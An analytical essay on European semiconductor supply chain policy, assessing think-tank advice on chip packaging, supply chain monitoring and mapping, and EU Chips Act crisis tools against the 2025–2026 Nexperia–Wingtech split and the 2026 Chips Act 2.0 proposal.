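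Attackers usually prefer to exploit a software flaw when they can, because it costs less than tampering with hardware. Tampering makes most sense against a few valuable targets, such as weapons or intelligence networks, and a government could protect those with a small trusted plant. The risk of tampering is a much weaker reason to package ordinary car and appliance chips in Europe, and those are most of what European chipmakers sell.

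### Packaging partners and "Chip Diplomacy"

Kleinhans and Lee recommended that the EU use its subsidy schemes to build packaging capacity at home, and that it spread the rest among partners such as Malaysia and Singapore. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics already had large plants in Malaysia.

Moving plants to Malaysia would help more against a blocked border than against espionage. The June report warned that Southeast Asian countries were becoming more closely tied to China's economy, so relocation might not resolve the security concerns. The December report added that Malaysia's government worked with Huawei on cybersecurity.

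Two years later, in *Chip Diplomacy*, Hess and Kleinhans examined official documents on what governments had agreed with each other and sorted the contents into five areas: policy, research, commercial cooperation, crisis preparation and workforce. They listed 15 partnerships between two or three governments. The EU had five, with the United States, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The list included an agreement between Malaysia and the United States but none between Malaysia and the EU.

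The American agreements came closer to the 2021 advice than the European ones. Washington wanted to "friend-shore" packaging, which means moving it to friendly countries when it is too expensive to bring home. Its initiative with India, for example, encouraged joint ventures in packaging and mature nodes. The European Commission's agreements concentrated on research, early warning of shortages and openness about subsidies. They included few plans to build up industry in the partner country.

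Hess and Kleinhans could judge intentions much better than results. Many of the documents contained only phrases such as "exploring the creation of" a task force, and private companies would have to build any new plants. In October 2023 they were unsure whether the supply chain would spread out at all. They also noted that subsidies in Europe and the United States had attracted several investments in fabs but not in packaging.

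### Nexperia loses its packaging plants

The case of Nexperia tested the packaging argument in 2025. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, sells simple, cheap chips that carmakers use throughout a car's electrical system. It made wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sent them to Asia for packaging. About 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

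On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to any company majority-owned by a blacklisted firm, as Asia Times reports. The next day the Dutch economics minister intervened at Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. The minister cited "serious governance shortcomings" and aimed to keep Nexperia's products available in an emergency, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). On 4 October China blocked exports of Nexperia's products, which cut off supply.

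Carmakers had built up stocks after the pandemic, but not enough to wait for new suppliers. Volkswagen and the parts maker Bosch might need months to switch, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025). By the end of October the block was disrupting production at Honda, Mercedes and other companies, according to Reuters' *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers* (2025).

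The acute shortage eased in November. China exempted chips for civilian use from its export curbs and Volkswagen received its first deliveries, according to TechInformed's *China eases Nexperia chip export curbs for civilian use*. The Dutch government then suspended its intervention, but Nexperia stayed split. An Amsterdam court had suspended its chief executive, Wingtech's Zhang Xuezheng, and handed control of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia to a Dutch lawyer. The Chinese units had stopped answering to the Dutch headquarters. The headquarters cannot use the plants in China, and the Chinese units cannot get wafers from Europe.

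Both halves have spent the past year replacing what they lost. Nexperia had installed packaging capacity for about 55 billion chips a year in Malaysia and the Philippines by October 2026, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). The whole company used to ship more than 100 billion a year. Nexperia's revenue in the third quarter was $389 million, about 25% below the quarterly average for 2024, which still included the Chinese units.

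Nexperia's Chinese arm has turned to local wafers. In August it announced complete supply chains within China for two product types, after 330 days of disrupted deliveries from abroad, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). Its head expects local supply chains to cover all three main product lines by the end of 2026. The new wafers are larger and yield more than twice as many chips each, and the company has cut some prices. These are the company's own statements, and its Dongguan plant is still recovering. Even so, the European wafers have turned out to be replaceable, which fits China's strength at mature nodes.

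The split cost Nexperia $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, more than half of its annual revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Nexperia is also suing Wingtech and three others for $2 billion over the rival supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

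On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech and the Chinese unit to stop interfering in Nexperia's business, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the order has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, told Reuters that the two halves could still reunite. He also said that some customers now choose Nexperia because its supply chain no longer runs through China, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

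### Interruption, not tampering

Kleinhans and Lee were right that a European fab is of limited use if its wafers need packaging in China. But the harm came from halted deliveries rather than from tampering with chips, the risk they had stressed. The closest event to their scenario was Nexperia's warning that it could not guarantee the authenticity or quality of chips made in China after 13 October 2025 (Evertiq's *Nexperia Warns of China chip risks; German auto industry responds* (2025)). Nexperia was admitting that it had lost oversight of a factory, and it did not accuse anyone of sabotage.

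The June report had covered this danger better. In it, Lee and Kleinhans wrote that the concentration of packaging in Asia exposed chipmakers to interruptions, and that back-end trouble could substantially damage the wider economy. They also expected that setting up packaging elsewhere could be "relatively easily achieved". Nexperia already had plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, sold simple products and had good reason to hurry, but a year later it had capacity for roughly half of its old volume. Packaging may be easier to move than a leading-edge fab, but moving it can take much longer than the weeks in which a car factory runs out of chips.

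The dispute began over ownership, and the Washington think tank CEPA sees it as fundamentally about who controls the firms and factories that modern economies need. But the Dutch side won control of the shares in court and still could not get chips out of Dongguan, and Beijing could stop them at the border whoever owned the plant. A European government that bans Chinese takeovers but leaves the packaging in China would still have this problem.

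### What European packaging would cost

The main objection to moving packaging to Europe is cost. Kleinhans and Lee themselves expected Europe to keep relying on Taiwan and China because labour is cheaper and plants are larger there. Hess and Kleinhans wrote more bluntly in 2023 that neither the United States nor Europe could justify bringing back some labour-intensive, low-margin steps. That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 advice to subsidise packaging in Europe, unless the advice was mainly about advanced packaging, which is more automated and sells for more.

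Nexperia lost cheap packaging, which a European plant would struggle to provide for its products at a competitive price. Nexperia chose to expand in Malaysia and the Philippines instead. For such chips, the second half of the 2021 advice, on partners, looks stronger than the first. A government could still pay for some European capacity as insurance, but it would have to keep paying, because customers will go back to the cheaper supplier once a crisis is over.

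European subsidies have so far favoured advanced packaging. The EU Chips Act can support design and packaging as well as fabs, and in December 2024 the European Commission approved €1.3 billion of Italian aid for a packaging plant in Novara. The Singaporean company Silicon Box planned to spend a total of €3.2 billion on the plant. It is meant to join small, specialised chips into powerful processors, so it would have been little help to a carmaker waiting for parts from Dongguan.

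## How Europe should monitor the chip supply chain

In December 2021 Kleinhans and Lee also advised European governments to map the value chain continuously. Governments had been trying to understand this privately run chain through task forces and one-off reviews, which Kleinhans and Lee considered inadequate for such a complex and fast-moving industry.

Beijing seemed better placed than Washington to get data from chip companies. Chinese officials have links to the industry through steering groups and state investment funds, and a 2021 law lets them demand data on national security grounds. That August, China's market regulator investigated price gouging in car chips and fined offending firms up to RMB 1 million. When Washington asked chip companies around the world for detailed business data, TSMC and Samsung reportedly left out details about their customers, and the Taiwanese and South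 Korean governments publicly expressed concern.

Kleinhans and Lee wanted Europe to monitor the supply chain in cooperation with companies and other governments. They proposed greatly expanding the EU Observatory of Critical Technologies, a new unit at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and giving it a team of experts for each technology and close ties to national export control offices. A working group in a planned industry alliance would decide what information companies should share, in how much detail and how often. The EU would compare methods with Washington in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, where it might also get advance notice of American measures against China. The EU would also form partnerships with countries such as Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore, and talk to Taiwan despite the likely trouble with Beijing.

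They expected governments to need many years, perhaps a decade, to learn how to intervene usefully. In interface's *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions*, Kleinhans reported that the industry alliance still did not exist by 2024, partly because of a dispute over whether to admit companies from outside the EU.

### Why governments would not see a shortage coming

The Commission proposed the EU Chips Act in February 2022. Under the draft, member states would monitor "early warning indicators": supplies of materials and machines, forecast demand, unusual price rises, accidents, trade restrictions, and closures or takeovers of important companies. They would alert the Commission and discuss their findings in a new European Semiconductor Board. The Commission also wanted to add up companies' expected demand for each family of chips.

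Kleinhans, Hess and Denkena (2022), in *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #1*, doubted that chip companies would supply the data a government would need on their stocks, delivery times and how busy their fabs were. The draft had only one article on confidentiality and did not settle whether the Commission could pass the data to Washington. It also offered chipmakers nothing in return, since the benefits would go to their customers. When the US Department of Commerce asked for information in 2021, it received 164 responses, of which only 44 came from chip companies and 55 from industries that buy chips. That fits the argument, but the evidence would be stronger if we knew how many companies of each kind could have answered.

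Specialists also find the chip market hard to forecast. Kleinhans and colleagues compared analysts' one-year forecasts with the actual market from 2014 to 2021 and found that they were off by about 6% on average, and that errors above 10% were normal. All the analysts expected growth in 2015, but the market shrank. Because the comparison concerns total sales, it is evidence mainly against one of the Commission's indicators. Detecting a fab fire or an export ban doesn't require a demand forecast.

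Their earthquake example is more persuasive. Suppose an earthquake cuts the output of one microcontroller, a small chip that controls a device. Whether a factory that uses the chip stops depends on whether another microcontroller fits its product, how much stock the factory and its distributors hold, and whether another fab can take over production. An outsider can't track all that for every car, washing machine and hospital scanner, and the Commission had estimated that the entire Act would need nine additional full-time staff.

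Even with perfect data, a government could not adjust a company's stocks, find a substitute chip or move production. Kleinhans and colleagues therefore wanted chip companies to disclose more, such as where they make and package a given chip, and wanted their customers to do the monitoring. Governments would help write common standards and might eventually make them compulsory. This approach relies on companies that were also unprepared for the 2020 shortage, even though they had their own analyses as well as the market forecasts.

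### What to map, and who should do it

Hess and Kleinhans (2022) argue in *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #2* that a ministry that wants to restrict an export or block a takeover needs to know who depends on whom in the chip supply chain. A ministry that opposes such measures needs to know this too, because other governments will use them.

Officials would map the supply chain at the level of inputs, production steps and finished products. The first two levels also appear in the 2021 reports. Finished products are a separate level because a memory chip and a 5G radio chip have different materials, makers and markets. At each level, officials would ask about the market (who sells, how concentrated supply is, how far buyers are locked in), the technology (what it does, how it is developing, whether armed forces use it) and the barriers to entry (capital, skills, patents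 and certification).

Hess and Kleinhans suggested starting with a narrow part of the supply chain, such as the photoresists for EUV lithography, because nobody could study the whole chain at once. Commercial databases already contained much of the information. Several EU and national offices were each mapping parts of the chain for their own purposes. Hess and Kleinhans wanted a common framework, run either by one central unit or through regular meetings of the existing offices. They estimated that this would cost tens of millions of euros, a thousandth of what governments were planning to spend on subsidies.

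| | Supply chain monitoring | Value chain mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Foresee and prevent shortages | Understand long-term dependence and chokepoints |
| Example of a question | Will this microcontroller run short in spring? | Which countries could cut Europe off from EUV photoresist? |
| Information | Stocks, delivery times, fab utilisation | Market shares, barriers to entry, technology trends |
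| Frequency | Close to real time | Every six months |
| Who should do it | Chip companies and their customers | A dedicated government unit |

The two tasks overlapped in the December 2021 advice. Kleinhans and Lee wanted European authorities to "map, monitor and raise their visibility" of the chain, partly to identify potential shortages over the long term. The 2022 briefs still recommend mapping and partnerships and still oppose one-off reviews, but they leave the search for shortages to industry. This change of position on monitoring is sensible. The earlier report had already acknowledged that nobody knew how much detail companies should share with governments, and the Commission's draft showed what asking for a great deal of it would look like.

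Hess and Kleinhans thought half-yearly updates would be enough because market positions and chokepoints change slowly. They do, but governments can decide quickly to use a chokepoint. In 2025 Washington imposed licences on chip design software in May and dropped them in July, so both decisions could have fallen between two updates. A map would have shown that Europe's designers were exposed to such a decision, though predicting it is a job for diplomats.

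### Emergency powers

The draft Act also gave the Commission crisis tools. It could buy chips on behalf of several countries and order subsidised fabs to serve critical industries first. Member states could restrict exports. Kleinhans and Hess (2022), in *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #3*, tested each tool against chips, production steps and inputs, and added national stockpiles because some governments were considering them. They found no combination they could call effective.

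Even a priority order can take months to deliver chips. Suppose a European ventilator maker runs out of a microcontroller, and the Commission tells a subsidised fab to make it before other orders. If the fab already produces that chip, manufacturing takes four to six months. If engineers designed the chip for another company's fab, they have to redesign it first, which can take more than nine months. The ventilator maker would then wait at least 13 months in total.

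When a fab moves one order up the queue, other customers lose their place. Fabs ran at 95–100% of capacity in several quarters of the shortage, so they had little idle capacity. The fab may also depend on another company for packaging, and it was unclear whether the prioritized order would bind that company. Moving an order up the queue also achieves little if the fab is short of a gas or a packaging material.

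The tool can still help despite the delay. The shortage had lasted more than two years when Kleinhans and Hess wrote, so a ventilator maker could still have used chips that arrived after six months. A stronger objection is that the order adds no capacity and only decides which buyers go without. Sometimes a government should make that choice, for instance between ventilators and luxury cars. Kleinhans and Hess allow for this in a footnote. They write that if the EU keeps the tools, it should reserve them for vital sectors such as defence, medical devices and energy, and help only buyers that did everything they could to avoid running out.

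A joint purchase or stockpile of chips would probably contain the wrong ones, because a modern car contains about a thousand chips, which differ between manufacturers and even between models. If Europe restricted exports of machines or chemicals, the United States and Japan would probably retaliate, and European fabs need supplies from both countries. The best option Kleinhans and Hess found was a shared reserve of gases that every fab uses, but even that might encourage fabs to hold less stock of their own.

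Companies have few quick remedies either. A fab may need more than a year to approve a new chemical supplier and about 18 months to add a process node, and building a new fab takes more than three years. Kleinhans and Hess therefore put prevention first. They argue that manufacturers that buy chips should stop relying on just-in-time delivery and hold larger stocks, which they can afford because chips are usually a small part of a product's cost. If manufacturers do not change, Kleinhans and Hess say governments should consider requiring these changes by law.

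### Mapping research by counting papers

Hess also worked on the 2021 and 2023 studies of conference papers, which are close to the mapping she recommends. The papers came from three conferences: IEDM, which covers devices and manufacturing; ISSCC, which covers circuits; and the VLSI symposia, which cover both. Each paper counted once for each country where at least one of its authors worked.

interface's first study covered 1995 to 2020. Europe's share, including the United Kingdom, rose from 13% to 25%, although European companies had less than 10% of world chip sales throughout. China's share grew from 4% in 2015 to 10% in 2020, when it overtook Japan. Almost half of China's papers had European or American co-authors.

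For the 2023 edition, interface separated companies from universities and research institutes and recorded where each organisation was headquartered. A paper by engineers at Huawei's HiSilicon in Leuven, Belgium, for example, would count for Belgium by address and for China by headquarters. The near-tie between China and the EU in 2022 comes from the study's comparison of academic research.

Details about who writes the papers are more useful to a ministry than the ranking. Research institutes contributed 36% of the EU's papers in 2022, twice as many as EU companies did. In 2019, imec alone contributed to 48 papers, while the EU's entire chip industry contributed to 26. Since 2011, EU universities and institutes have written more papers with companies outside the EU than with companies inside it. Europe's research is strong, but interface warns that foreign companies may take some of the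 commercial benefit.

China's share of chip research depends heavily on which papers one counts. TechPowerUp's *China Doubles Down on Semiconductor Research, Outpacing US with High-Impact Papers* (2025) reports that Chinese institutions contributed 34% of nearly 475,000 articles on chip design and fabrication from 2018 to 2023, compared with 18% from European institutions and 15% from American ones. At the three selective conferences that interface studied, China had 10% of the papers in 2020 and the United States about 40%. China has since advanced at selective conferences too. ISSCC accepted 59 papers from China and 42 from North America for its 2023 meeting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite Chip Ban, U.S. Trails China in Published Research Papers*. The widest count is in *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research*, by the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES,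 which reports that China accounted for 44% of the world's semiconductor publications in 2024.

Paper counts are a particularly poor guide to companies. Industry papers at the three conferences peaked in 2003 and then declined, and interface could not tell why. A company that publishes less may be doing less research or keeping more of it secret. Chinese companies had presented few papers by 2022, yet a year later SMIC was making 7nm processors for Huawei. A government that judged Chinese fabs by their conference papers would have underestimated them, so the map also needs market and technical data.

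### The Chips Act of 2023

The Chips Act came into force in September 2023. According to Kleinhans, writing for interface, it had few, if any, substantial changes from the draft. It still included the crisis tools that he and Hess had called ineffective, but it also provided for a strategic mapping of the chip sector, which was close to what they had asked for.

The staff shortage that the briefs had warned about then hampered the mapping. Many member states responded half-heartedly when the Commission asked them to map their chip industries, and the Commission lacked the resources to do it in useful detail. In 2024 "two handfuls" of people in the responsible department worked full-time on chips, while the US chips office had more than 140 staff by August 2023. Congress had let the Commerce Department spend up to 2% of its chip money, about $1 billion, on salaries and expenses. Germany, which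 had no written chip strategy, was preparing to give more than €20 billion to a few fabs.

The EU's best-known target was to make 20% of the world's chips, by value, by 2030. The EU will probably miss it, according to Science|Business' *Plotting the course to a stronger semiconductor industry*. Kleinhans thought it was the wrong target. Fabs are specialised and a car needs many kinds of chip, so Europe could reach 20% and still depend on foreign fabs for most of those kinds. He preferred Japan's aim of making other countries depend on its suppliers.

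### Chips Act 2.0 and the power to demand information

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission published its proposed replacement for the first Chips Act, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as Chips Act 2.0. The proposal becomes law only if the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text. The first Act took 19 months from proposal to entry into force.

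According to *Chips Act 2.0*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, the plan would further develop the mapping and monitoring and provide for requests for information from the supply chain. AENEAS, a European electronics industry association, writes in its own *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) that the proposal would also set up a platform where companies can share supply chain information. Despite the objections in the third brief, the proposal would keep priority orders and common purchasing, according to the legislative tracker BILL.

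The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, first gave the package's assessment a negative opinion, then a positive one with reservations on 30 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The board found that the plan to favour "trusted chips" was too vague and that the analysis of possible waste was too thin. In response, the Commission turned the plan into a recommendation. Public buyers in critical sectors could ask bidders where the chips in their products come from and whether they have a second source, and could consider the answers alongside price. A hospital, for example, could favour a scanner maker with a safer chip supply. The recommendation is close to the briefs' advice to make manufacturers responsible for their own supply, but it is voluntary and doesn't cover private buyers.

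The Commission departs most from the briefs in wanting to be able to request information outside a crisis. It argues that the present system relies too much on voluntary answers and doesn't produce enough information in time, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem*. The Commission also points to repeated shortages since 2020 and attempts at economic coercion. In 2022 it made another good argument, that industry schemes cover only individual supply chains. A carmaker and a medical device maker may both rely on the same fab without knowing it, and somebody has to combine their information.

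According to both the Commission and the briefs, companies volunteer too little information. Requiring them to share more would address the missing incentive, but not the lack of trust or expert staff. Such a requirement would also have limited reach, because many of the most important companies are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. Even the US government, which had said it could use emergency powers to compel disclosure, reportedly did not get everything it asked for in 2021.

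But leaving monitoring to industry has not worked well either. Carmakers had years to learn from the 2020 shortage and still had too little stock when China blocked Nexperia's exports in October 2025. Monitoring prices and delivery times would hardly have helped, because the block came within days of the Dutch intervention. A map of the supply chain could have shown years earlier how much depended on the plant in Dongguan.

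The new power therefore makes more sense for mapping the supply chain than for predicting shortages. Officials could ask companies once or twice a year where they make and package their most important chips. This information is less sensitive than order books and stays useful for longer, and a small team could analyse it.
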